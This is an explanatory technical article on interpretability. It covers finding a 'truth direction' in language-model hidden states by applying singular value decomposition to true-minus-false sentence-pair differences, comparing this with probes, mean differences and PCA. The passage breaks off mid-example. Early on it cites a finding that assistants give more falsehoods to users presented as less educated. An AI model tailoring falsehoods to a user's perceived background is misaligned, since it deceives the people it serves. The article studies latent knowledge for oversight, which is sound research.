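# Finding a truth direction without training a probe: singular value decomposition of hidden-state differences between true and false statements

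## Reading truth from a model's internal states

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, which differ slightly between "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Simple factual statements tend to fall on one side of the space these numbers span if they are true, and on the other side if they are false. A *truth direction* is a direction in that space along which the two groups separate. It can be used to score a new statement with a single short calculation.

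Researchers usually find a truth direction by training a small classifier on statements that people have labelled true or false. Another method, which needs no training, takes pairs of nearly identical sentences, one true and one false, and subtracts the model's hidden state for one from its hidden state for the other. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factorising a matrix, then finds the direction that accounts for more of these differences than any other.

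Researchers look at a model's internal states because its output can be false even when the network has the means to get the answer right. Burns, Ye and colleagues argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat human misconceptions, and one trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that its raters cannot detect. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite an experiment in which assistants output more falsehoods when the prompt contained the biography of a less-educated user. In that case, the correct answer may well be recoverable from the model's internal states.

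### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of *d* numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a *hidden state*. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small open model that Vicidomini (2026) examined most closely in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, has 28 layers and *d* = 1,536.

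Each layer has two components. The attention component brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward network transforms what is already at the position. Both add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state entering layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the attention contribution and $f_\ell$ is the feed-forward contribution. The running sum is called the *residual stream*, a term from the analysis of transformers (the standard language-model architecture) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because each layer adds to this sum, anything one layer adds along a given direction remains in later layers unless another layer adds something that cancels it.

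A sentence has one hidden state per token at each layer, so we have to choose which to read. In a model that generates text from left to right, each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so only a state at the end of the sentence can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark provide more direct evidence about which states to read. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, a prompt ending "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:" and saved its hidden states. They then replaced "Toronto" with "Chicago", which makes the statement false, and ran the prompt again, swapping in the saved states one at a time and recording how far each swap moved the model's prediction towards "TRUE".

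Three groups of states had a large effect. Two are unsurprising: one sits over the city's name, and one already encodes the answer that the model is about to give. The remaining group sits over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Since these tokens are the same in both prompts, the swap can only have carried over something that the model had computed about the earlier text. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that these states store whether the statement is true, and took their later measurements there. (The largest LLaMA-2 model showed the effect less consistently across contexts.)

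### Projecting a state onto a direction

No single entry of a hidden state need correspond to anything a person would recognise. Early work looked for concepts in individual neurons, but a network can also represent a concept as a direction, that is, as a particular weighted combination of many entries. To measure how far a hidden state $h$ lies along a direction $v$ of length one, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results:

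$$s = h \cdot v = \sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j v_j$$

This is the *projection* of $h$ onto $v$. In two dimensions, for example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The state $(2, 1)$ projects to 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and the state $(-1, 0.5)$ projects to −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. If $v$ is a truth direction and higher values indicate truth, the first statement scores as more likely to be true. But the state $(-2, 4)$ also projects to 2.0, although it is far from $(2, 1)$. A projection reduces *d* dimensions to one number, so two statements that the network represents quite differently can receive the same score.

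All states with the same score lie on a flat surface perpendicular to $v$, called a hyperplane. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) therefore defines the truth direction as the perpendicular to a hyperplane that separates true statements from false ones. Both $v$ and $-v$ are perpendicular to the same hyperplanes, so the geometry alone doesn't determine which of the two points toward the true statements.

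### Linear probes and the mean difference

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's hidden states. The researcher records these states on labelled examples and trains the classifier on them, leaving the model unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study the individual layers of a network.

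For truth, a *supervised linear probe* is usually a logistic regression. It assigns each hidden state a probability of being true,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is a vector of *d* weights, $b$ is a single number that shifts the threshold, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy,

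$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right]$$

with $y_i = 1$ for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The sum grows without limit as the probe becomes confident of a wrong answer. One simple fitting procedure starts with all weights at zero, so that every statement gets probability 0.5, and then repeatedly adds to $w$ a small multiple of $\sum_i (y_i - p_i)h_i$. Each step pulls $w$ towards the states of true statements that the probe underrates and pushes it away from the states of false statements that it overrates. The function is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a valley that is not the lowest. If some hyperplane separates the training data perfectly, though, the sum keeps shrinking as $w$ grows longer and the fit never settles. Practitioners therefore usually add a penalty on the squared length of $w$, as Vicidomini does in the probe he uses for comparison.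 The fitted $w$, scaled to length one, is the probe's direction.

When a linear probe predicts well, the hidden states contain the information in a form the probe can read, but the model may not use that information to produce its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as a limit of probing in general.

A cruder recipe also works. Average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false statements, and subtract:

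$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

This is the *mean difference*, and Marks and Tegmark call the probe they build on it a mass-mean probe. Computing the mean difference involves no optimisation. When the data come in matched pairs, it equals the average of the differences within the pairs. It still needs a label for every statement, because the true and false groups are averaged separately. Its direction can differ from the one found by logistic regression, which may tilt its direction to classify the training examples better.

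### Scoring a direction fairly

A direction gives each statement a score, and a good one gives true statements higher scores than false ones. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.5, −0.4 and −1.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A direction unrelated to truth has an AUC of 0.5 on average. A direction that separates the two groups perfectly but points the wrong way has an AUC of 0, because every false statement scores above every true one. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

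The score is informative only on statements that were not used to find the direction. Vicidomini's smallest dataset has 45 pairs, or 90 statements, in a space of 1,536 dimensions. A hyperplane can almost always separate so few points in so many dimensions, even if their labels are random, so a probe's perfect score on its own training data is no evidence that it has found a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. Vicidomini divided his pairs into five parts, or folds, and tested on each in turn after fitting on the other four. He kept both sentences of a pair in the same fold because a direction fitted on "The Sun is a star" would have an unfair advantage when tested on "The Sun is a planet".

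When researchers scan every layer and report the best one, some of the result is luck. To measure how much, Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within his 45 pairs, reran the whole procedure, including the search over layers, and repeated this 200 times. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.588 on these meaningless labels and reached about 0.66 or more in one run in twenty, so an AUC of 0.6 would be unremarkable on that dataset.

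A high held-out score can mislead if all the statements follow one template, because any shortcut in the training set then also works on the test set. For a stricter test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") and tested them on claims about what Spanish words mean in English. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, accuracy on the translations exceeded 95% with every probing technique they tried, which a shortcut specific to numbers is very unlikely to have produced.

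### Finding the direction without a classifier

A logistic probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B has more than 1,500 adjustable weights and can use any feature that happens to track the labels. It also needs those labels, and Burns and colleagues were interested in cases where people cannot supply them because they cannot judge the answer themselves. The mean difference can be computed without fitting a classifier, but it still needs labels. Methods built on pairs try to find the direction using only the contrast between two nearly identical texts whose relevant difference is that one is true and the other false.

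The idea predates the work on truth. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector regardless of context. They used 300-dimensional embeddings trained on Google News text, took ten word pairs such as she/he and daughter/son, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. Ideally the ten differences would be identical, but they pointed in different directions, partly because some words have other meanings ("man the station") and partly because word counts in any finite body of text are noisy. The researchers therefore applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences, whereas sets of ten random vectors had no such dominant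 direction.

That comparison shows that the ten differences share something, but it cannot establish that the shared thing is gender. To test this, the group asked crowdworkers to list words that are female or male by definition, then classified each word by whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he". This gave the right answer for 92% of the words. The test used only that pair, not the combined direction.

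When each set of words is a pair, the algorithm Bolukbasi and colleagues published performs the same computation later applied to truth. It measures each word from the midpoint of its pair, which puts the two words at plus and minus half their difference $d_i$. Summing over pairs gives the matrix $\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}$, whose leading direction is the one SVD extracts from the list of differences.

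Burns and colleagues applied the approach to truth in the hidden states of language models. They built each contrast pair by attaching "Yes" and "No" to the same question, so that one of the two texts is true. Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), still trains a probe on these pairs, but without truth labels. They also tried taking the top principal component of the pair differences. A year later, Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled data and argued for using the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements.

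Vicidomini's July 2026 paper applies SVD to pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one content word, like the two about the Sun, and is the fullest account of this form of the method. He cites Burns and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark, but not Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose procedure is the closest to his. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and no independent replication is known. He has released his code, reports predictions that failed, and retracts some of his earlier interpretations. He thanks Boaz Nadler, a co-author of *Truth is Universal* (2024), a study of truth directions and negation, for detailed comments on an earlier version of the first part, though these are not a substitute for peer review.

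All 14 models Vicidomini tested have fewer than four billion parameters, and a model's size may affect whether its hidden states separate true statements from false ones. When Marks and Tegmark plotted hidden states for their number comparisons, the statements clustered by surface features, such as the presence of the word "eighty", in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but separated by truth in the 13-billion-parameter model. Most of Vicidomini's models are newer, and he tested them on different material, so the LLaMA-2 result does not directly apply to them. Still, it means that a direction that separates true from false sentences in a model of this size could reflect a surface feature instead of truth.

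## What a minimal pair cancels and what it leaves in

A *minimal pair* is two sentences that differ in one content word, so that one is true and the other false. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" are a minimal pair. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a sphere" are not, because both are true. "The Sun is a star" and "Madrid is in Peru" are not a minimal pair either, because their hidden states will differ in topic as well as truth.

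To see what subtraction does, suppose that the hidden states of pair $i$ are sums of three parts:

$$h_i^{T} = c_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_i t + w_i^{T}, \qquad h_i^{F} = c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_i t + w_i^{F}$$

Here $c_i$ is everything the two sentences share, such as the topic and the grammatical form. The vector $t$ is the truth direction, and $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the model separates true from false for this particular fact. The last part, $w_i$, is whatever else the changed word brings with it. Subtracting the false state from the true one gives

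$$d_i = \alpha_i t + (w_i^{T} - w_i^{F})$$

Subtracting one state from the other removes the part they share, doubles the truth part, and leaves the difference between the two words. For example, with made-up coordinates for topic, truth and word meaning, if the "star" sentence has the state (6, 1, 0.5) and the "planet" sentence has (6, −1, −1.5), the difference is (0, 2, 2). Topic was by far the largest coordinate in both states and is now zero, but word meaning is now as large as truth.

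In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) describe the ideal case, in which the two states of every pair differ only by some multiple of $t$. They don't expect real data to reach this ideal, because isolating one feature perfectly is impossible in practice, and a model may represent even a perfect set of pairs imperfectly.

The equations hold for any two vectors, because one can always write them as their average plus and minus half their difference, and the average cancels on subtraction. The substantive assumption is that the remaining difference splits into a truth part, which has the same direction in every pair, and a word part. Nothing in the hidden states marks which part is which. The shared words may also contribute differently to the two states. For example, "planet" can change how the network represents "Sun", and that change ends up in $w_i$. Vicidomini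 raises a related problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. If the two sentences go to different sub-networks, the difference between their hidden states comes partly from those sub-networks computing different functions. He did not test how often this happens.

Using many pairs helps somewhat with the word part. If each word is the true answer as often as it is the false one, its own contribution to the mean difference averages out to zero. SVD uses squared projections, so these contributions don't cancel. For example, word effects of +2 in one pair and −2 in another average to zero, but their squares add up to 8.

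### Swapping a word, inserting "not", appending an answer

Researchers also make contrast pairs in ways that don't involve swapping a content word, and each leaves something different in the subtraction.

Swapping a content word changes the word's meaning, its frequency and its probability in that sentence, and may change the number of tokens. These effects vary from pair to pair, so they are hard to remove but less likely to all point in the same direction.

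Inserting "not" ("Grass is green", "Grass is not green") makes the same change every time. Subtract the negated sentence from the affirmative one, and the difference is $s_i\alpha_i t - p$. Here $p$ is the effect of the negation, and $s_i$ is +1 if the affirmative sentence is true and −1 if it is false. If every affirmative sentence in the dataset is true, all the differences contain truth and negation in one fixed combination, and adding more pairs of the same sort will never separate them. A mixture of true and false affirmative sentences solves this, because the truth part then changes sign while $p$ stays put. (Negation may also alter the direction along which a model represents truth.)

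When a pair is made by adding opposite answers to the same text, its two versions differ only in the last word. Besides "Yes" and "No", Burns and colleagues used answers such as "Positive" and "Negative" for the sentiment of a review. They recognised that the difference between the two states would reflect the added word as well as truth. To remove the word's effect, they subtracted the mean state of all the "Yes" texts from the state of each one, then did the same for the "No" texts.

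This works because the unwanted difference is constant. Write the pair difference as $s_i\alpha t + (u_{yes} - u_{no})$, with $s_i = +1$ when "Yes" is correct and −1 when "No" is, and for simplicity with the same $\alpha$ for every question. Subtracting the two averages leaves

$$\tilde d_i = (s_i - \bar s)\,\alpha t$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the $s_i$. In a balanced dataset $\bar s = 0$, and the truth part survives whole. If "Yes" is correct for 80% of the questions, $\bar s = 0.6$, and the average squared size of the truth part falls to 64% of what it was. If "Yes" is always correct, nothing is left. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets.

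"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tests whether its trained probe, CCS, depends on the particular answer words. A probe trained on Amazon reviews, with sentiment labels as answers, averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks, compared with 71.2% when training and testing used the same dataset. A probe that only detected the word "Positive" could not have transferred this well. Appended answers can still differ in other ways. For instance, when "choice 1" and "choice 2" refer to two possible events, one event may be more unpleasant than the other.

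Centring the differences, by subtracting their average, does not remove the effect of swapped content words, because the words change from pair to pair and there is no constant to subtract. Vicidomini also always subtracts the false statement's hidden state from the true one's, so the average difference contains the truth component, and centring would remove it.

He also proposes comparing arithmetic statements such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", which differ in just the operator. The hidden states at the end of the two statements could differ only if the network had carried something forward from the middle. He has not yet run this experiment.

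### The final full stop

In most minimal pairs the swapped word comes last, so it matters a lot whether the sentence ends with that word or with a full stop. Vicidomini builds each sentence from a prompt, a space, the answer and a full stop, and takes the hidden state at the full stop, so both sentences in a pair end in the same token. At the embedding layer, before the network has combined information across positions, the two states are identical, every pair difference is zero and the AUC is 0.500. This result is guaranteed, so it is useful only as a check that the software takes the state from the right position.

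Without the full stop, the last token is the answer word, and the AUC at the embedding layer averages 0.534 over six models. The state at this layer contains no information about the rest of the sentence, so the choice of answer word alone predicts truth only slightly better than chance. A high AUC at the answer word in later layers must therefore come mostly from how the network processes the word in its context.

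Leaving out the full stop has a larger effect on the comparison with a supervised probe. The probe's AUC exceeds that of the SVD axis by 0.094 with the full stop, but by only 0.016 without it. Someone who had used only sentences without the full stop would conclude that a single direction captures nearly everything a linear probe can find.

The two choices also give different directions. The SVD axes with and without the full stop have a cosine of 0.474, or an angle of about 62 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 1,536 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the axes are substantially related but far from interchangeable. Vicidomini confirmed that the full stop caused the difference by rebuilding the sentences without it, which reproduced an axis from his earlier work with a cosine of 1.000. He also fitted separate axes to different relations, such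 as citizenship and mother tongue, and compared the angles among them under the two conventions. These angles correlated at 0.775, so the two conventions have more structure in common than the overall axes suggest.

The smaller gap at the answer word is poor evidence that the axis there is a better measure of truth. The residual stream at that position includes the answer word's embedding, and the network could already have compared the word with its prediction. The state may therefore reflect which word appeared and how well it fits, without representing whether the sentence is true. The full stop is the same token in both sentences, so any difference there must have come through attention. But attention can copy the answer word, or a trace of how unexpected it was, as easily as it can copy a judgement of truth. Marks and Tegmark's swapping experiment is better evidence that the states at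 these two positions affect the model's answer, although it did not isolate the direction that SVD finds.

Schouten and Bloem independently compared the same two positions in layer 16 of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. On statements about which country a city is in, the top principal component of the pair differences classified 99% correctly at the answer word and 51% at the full stop. The information was still present at the full stop in the second component, which reached 97%. On number comparisons, the top component fell from 100% at the answer word to 56% at the full stop, where the fourth component reached 94%. But on Spanish–English translations, the top component scored 98% at the answer word and 99% at the full stop, so moving to the full stop doesn't always shift truth to a lower component.

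One of Vicidomini's controls doesn't support the conclusion he drew from it. He fitted an axis to each of 33 relations at the embedding layer and found that all 528 cosines between them were 1.0000. He took this as evidence that the network's layers create the differences between relations rather than inherit them from the vocabulary. But an untrained network would give the same cosines, because the full stop has the same embedding in both statements of a pair and every pair difference at that layer is therefore zero. SVD has nothing to fit and presumably returns the same default vector each time.

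### The sentences

Vicidomini compiled his 45 pairs himself from common facts that small models usually get right: capitals, currencies, chemical symbols and book authors. He also used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. He advises against mixing datasets, because differences in sentence format can then be mistaken for differences in content.

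Most of his results come from 250 pairs drawn from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). That paper studied how to change a single fact in a model's weights, for example so that the model places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), CounterFact has 21,919 records, adapted from Wikidata and an existing set of fact templates called ParaRel. Each record contains a prompt, the correct answer and a false one, so completing each prompt with both answers is an easy way to produce many minimal pairs. The dataset has only 749 different answers, so the same ones recur often, which may be why the word alone indicates so little about whether a statement is true at the embedding layer.

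Vicidomini acknowledges that CounterFact was not designed for this use, and counts that as a limitation of every part of his paper. He describes it as material for activation patching (swapping saved hidden states into another run) at the subject of the sentence, not for reading at the end whether the sentence is true. Meng and colleagues actually had a slightly different purpose, testing edits to a model's weights, and this affected which falsehoods they included.

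### When the false word is also the less likely one

Earlier tests of editing methods often used new facts that the model already rated as likely, which made the methods look better than they were. Meng and colleagues therefore chose false answers that the model initially scored lower than the correct ones. *AKEW* (2024), a later editing benchmark, gives an example from CounterFact in which the maker of the iPhone 5 changes from Apple to Iveco, a truck manufacturer. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) still lists the false claims' lower initial likelihood as a key challenge of CounterFact.

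This is useful for testing edits but awkward for finding a truth direction. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the 7,500 records on which Meng and colleagues tested it, and the larger GPT-J did so in 16.3% of 2,000 records. Someone who always picked the more probable answer would be right about 78% of the time with GPT-2 XL and 84% with GPT-J, without any representation of truth beyond the model's ordinary next-word predictions. The rates will differ for the models Vicidomini used, but the bias comes from how the dataset was selected.

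In the equation for the pair difference, probability is part of the word term. Suppose the state at the end of a sentence varies along some direction $u$ according to how expected the answer was. Then

$$d_i = \alpha_i t + \beta_i u + r_i$$

where $\beta_i$ is positive whenever the true answer is the more probable one, and $r_i$ is what remains of the difference between the words. Other effects of the words may average out over many pairs, but this one has the same sign in most of them, so even the mean difference will lean towards $u$. The definition of a minimal pair does nothing to prevent this. "The iPhone 5 was produced by Apple" and "The iPhone 5 was produced by Iveco" differ in one content word and in truth value, exactly as required.

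A truth direction and a probability direction rank a pair differently only when the false answer is the more probable one. For example, a model may well find "Sydney" more likely than "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", and a direction that tracks probability would then rank the two sentences wrongly. TruthfulQA should contain more such cases than CounterFact, because its false answers are often ones that people actually give. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC of the SVD axis is 0.795 on CounterFact and 0.656 on TruthfulQA. Vicidomini attributes the drop to the model's weaker knowledge of the more ambiguous material. A direction that partly tracks probability would also produce a drop, so we can't tell from these two numbers which explanation is right.

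### When the model does not know the fact

A pair can also meet the definition when the model has no information about which sentence is true. For example, if the model has no information about which position a footballer played in, $\alpha_i$ is close to zero, and the difference between the hidden states comes from the two words that differ. The pair still adds a row to the data that SVD uses to find the direction.

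A small $\alpha_i$ can also occur when the model is able to evaluate a statement but doesn't do so. Burns and colleagues point out that the model must both have this ability and be using it as it processes the text, and that it is unclear when both conditions hold.

Vicidomini recommends checking what a model can do before studying its hidden states. In an informal trial, he gave Qwen2.5-1.5B syllogisms with invented words (e.g. "a grok is heavier than a blarn"), and the model did not draw the conclusion. Measuring the geometry of logical truth in that model would have produced only noise, which is easy to mistake for a complicated representation.

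For facts, he measures a *know-rate*. He gives the model 200 CounterFact prompts without their answers, lets it continue each one with the most probable token at every step, and counts how often the correct answer appears. All 14 models missed more than half of the answers. Their scores ranged from 52 out of 200 for a small Granite model from IBM to 85 for Llama-3.2-3B, with Qwen2.5-1.5B at 64.

Vicidomini notes that the know-rate is a lower bound because it depends on matching a string. A model that continues "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "the study of radiation" gets no credit because it has not produced the word "physics". He also warns against comparing know-rates between model families.

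One can use the know-rate to check whether the SVD axis responds only to facts that the model knows. Imagine an axis that separates the known facts perfectly and is at chance on the others. If the model knows a share $k$ of the facts, the highest AUC such an axis could reach is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)^2$$

because only comparisons between an unknown true statement and an unknown false one are left to chance. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B completed 69 of the 200 prompts, so $k = 0.345$ and the ceiling is about 0.79. Vicidomini's axis reached 0.876 on this model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the ceiling is 0.77 and the axis reached 0.79, which is within sampling error, and several other models stay well below theirs.

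In the Gemma model, then, the axis also separates many statements whose facts the model failed to complete. The model may store far more of these facts than the string match detects. Or the axis may respond to plausibility, which a model can estimate without having stored the fact. For example, a person with a French name is more likely to have French as a mother tongue, even if the model has no information about that person. Both explanations could be true.

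For some later analyses, Vicidomini excludes relations on which a model's AUC is 0.6 or lower, reasoning that the model doesn't know enough about them. For OLMo-2-1B, only 13 of 33 relations pass. The filter raises the correlation between repeated runs on different samples of sentences from 0.586 to 0.905, so it does remove unstable measurements. But it selects relations by how well an axis separates true statements from false ones, not by whether the model can complete the facts, so it provides no independent evidence that ignorance caused the low scores.

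## From pair differences to a direction

Each minimal pair yields one difference vector, which mixes truth with whatever else the changed word brings along. The SVD axis is the single direction that best fits the whole collection of differences. Vicidomini computes it separately at each layer:

1. Run the model on both sentences of every training pair and record the hidden state at the final full stop.
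2. Subtract the false sentence's state from the true one's, and stack the *n* differences as the rows of a matrix $D$ with *d* columns.
3. Factorise $D = USV^{\top}$ and keep $v_1$, the first column of $V$.
4. Project the training states onto $v_1$. If the true statements score lower on average than the false ones, replace $v_1$ with $-v_1$.
5. Score a new statement by projecting its hidden state onto the result, $s = h \cdot v_1$.

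With 250 pairs and five folds, the matrix for Qwen2.5-1.5B has 200 rows and 1,536 columns. The fit has its highest AUC at layer 16, and most of the results for that model come from that layer.

Step 4 is necessary because the factorisation determines a line but not which end of it corresponds to true statements. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for changing a model's behaviour through its hidden states, also compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples and flips the direction if the negative average is higher.

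### What the top singular vector maximises

In the factorisation, $S$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length one in hidden-state space. The entries of $U$ give the amount of each direction in each pair, so that

$$d_i = \sum_k \sigma_k u_{ik} v_k$$

To see why $v_1$ matters, take any unit vector $v$, project every difference onto it, square the projections and add them up:

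$$\sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2 = \lVert Dv \rVert^2 = v^{\top} D^{\top} D\, v$$

If $c_k$ is the component of $v$ along the $k$-th column of $V$, the sum becomes $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 c_k^2$. Because $v$ has length one, the $c_k^2$ add up to at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed $\sigma_1^2$. It reaches that value when $c_1 = 1$ and the other coefficients are zero, which means $v = v_1$. The top singular vector is therefore the unit vector with the largest sum of squared projections. It is also the eigenvector of $D^{\top}D$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\sigma_1^2$.

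Writing out that eigenvector equation gives a more concrete picture:

$$v_1 = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} \sum_i (d_i \cdot v_1)\, d_i$$

So $v_1$ is a sum of the pair differences, each weighted by its projection onto $v_1$. Differences that line up with $v_1$ get large weights, perpendicular ones get zero weight, and those that point the opposite way get negative weights, which reverses them. The mean difference gives every pair the same weight.

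The two methods also solve different fitting problems. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the vector $v$ that minimises the average of $\lVert d_i - v \rVert^2$. It is the best single vector to add to every false state to reach its true partner. The top singular vector solves a looser problem, minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert d_i - a_i v \rVert^2$$

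where each pair has its own multiplier $a_i$. This suits the ideal case that Schouten and Bloem describe, in which every difference is some multiple of the truth direction $t$. Then $D$ has only one non-zero singular value, and $v_1$ is exactly $t$, scaled to length one.

The extra freedom is useful if a model separates some facts much more strongly than others, but it also allows negative multipliers. Every row of Vicidomini's matrix is a true state minus a false one, so nearly every row should have a positive projection onto a good truth direction, but SVD does not use this information.

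### Four pairs by hand

Suppose a model has just three dimensions and four minimal pairs give these differences:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every pair moves by 2 along the first axis, and the remaining part, which we can think of as the effect of the particular words, differs from pair to pair. To get $D^{\top}D$, multiply the columns of $D$ with one another. The first column with itself gives 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16. The second gives 1 + 1 = 2, and so does the third. The products of different columns cancel, for example 2·1 + 2·(−1) = 0 for the first and second. So

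$$D^{\top}D = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is 16, and its eigenvector is the first axis, $v_1 = (1, 0, 0)$. The singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues, are 4, √2 and √2. Each row has a squared length of 5, which makes 20 in total, and $v_1$ accounts for 16 of that, or 80%.

Any other direction gives a smaller sum of squared projections. For example, projecting the four rows onto (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives 2.0, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.2, whose squares add up to 7.04. The same vector can also be a starting point for finding $v_1$. Multiplying it by $D^{\top}D$ gives (9.6, 1.6, 0), or about (0.986, 0.164, 0) after scaling to length one. Multiplying and scaling again gives about (0.9998, 0.021, 0). Repeating this step, called power iteration, converges to $v_1$ from almost any starting vector, and converges faster when $\sigma_1$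 is larger relative to $\sigma_2$.

The second and third singular values are equal here, so any direction in the plane of the second and third axes can serve equally well as $v_2$. Exact ties are rare in real data, but when two singular values are close, replacing a few pairs can change which direction has the larger one.

The percentage measures how much the differences have in common, which need not be truth.

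A second reason a good fit to the differences may not give good scores is that subtraction removes whatever the two sentences share, but the score of a single new statement, $h \cdot v_1$, includes it. Suppose the true and false states of every pair differ by 2 along $v_1$. If the shared part of one pair projects to 3, its true sentence scores 4 and its false sentence scores 2. If the shared part of another pair projects to 0, the scores are 1 and −1. The true sentence scores higher within both pairs, but the false sentence of the first pair (2) scores higher than the true sentence of the second (1). The AUC over all four true-false comparisons is 0.75. SVD cannot prevent this, since the shared parts are not in $D$.

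### Subtracting the mean

Most descriptions of this kind of method refer to principal component analysis (PCA) instead of SVD. The two are nearly the same computation, but PCA first subtracts the mean row from every row and then takes the singular vectors of the result. Subtracting the mean is routine for many kinds of data, but it can remove the truth signal from true-minus-false differences.

In the example, the mean row is (2, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves

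$$(0,1,0),\quad (0,-1,0),\quad (0,0,1),\quad (0,0,-1)$$

The component along the first axis, the only one that all four pairs shared, is now zero. The new matrix of squared sums is diag(0, 2, 2), so ordinary PCA returns some direction in the plane of the word effects.

Im and Li describe the extreme case, in which every pair difference is the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, but PCA has no first component because identical differences have no variance.

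A short identity shows what each method maximises. Write $\bar d$ for the mean row. For any unit vector $v$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2 = (\bar d \cdot v)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(d_i \cdot v - \bar d \cdot v\right)^2$$

The first term on the right is the squared average projection, and the second is the variance of the projections. The direction of the mean difference maximises the first term, ordinary PCA maximises the second, and the uncentred SVD maximises their sum. In the example, the first axis has a squared average of 4 and a variance of 0, while the second axis has a squared average of 0 and a variance of 0.5.

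The same relation holds between the matrices: centring turns $D^{\top}D$ into $D^{\top}D - n\,\bar d\,\bar d^{\top}$. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) uses this relation, though its formula omits the factor *n*, to work out what centring does when the top uncentred direction is parallel to the mean. The top direction loses its mean component, and in the cases the paper considers, the second uncentred direction becomes the first centred one. In the paper's data, the top uncentred direction was almost parallel to the mean.

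Centring does less damage when the model separates some facts strongly and others weakly, because the truth part then varies from pair to pair and some of it remains after centring. Take the differences (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1), whose mean is again (2, 0, 0). After centring, the first coordinates are −2, −2, 2 and 2, the matrix is diag(16, 2, 2), and PCA finds the first axis. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) proves more generally that if the direction of greatest variation around the mean is parallel to the mean, the centred and uncentred analyses have the same top direction. Centring is therefore risky when a model separates all its facts about equally well, although that case is otherwise the most convenient.

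The uncentred SVD avoids the risk, but it is biased by any other feature whose average difference across the pairs is not zero, because that feature also adds to the first term. If the true word is usually the more probable one, as in CounterFact, the average difference includes the effect of probability. Centring could not separate this effect from the truth signal because it would remove both.

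### When the signs are mixed

The trap exists only because all the rows run the same way, from false to true. Suppose we reverse the second and fourth rows of the original example:

$$(2,1,0),\quad (-2,1,0),\quad (2,0,1),\quad (-2,0,1)$$

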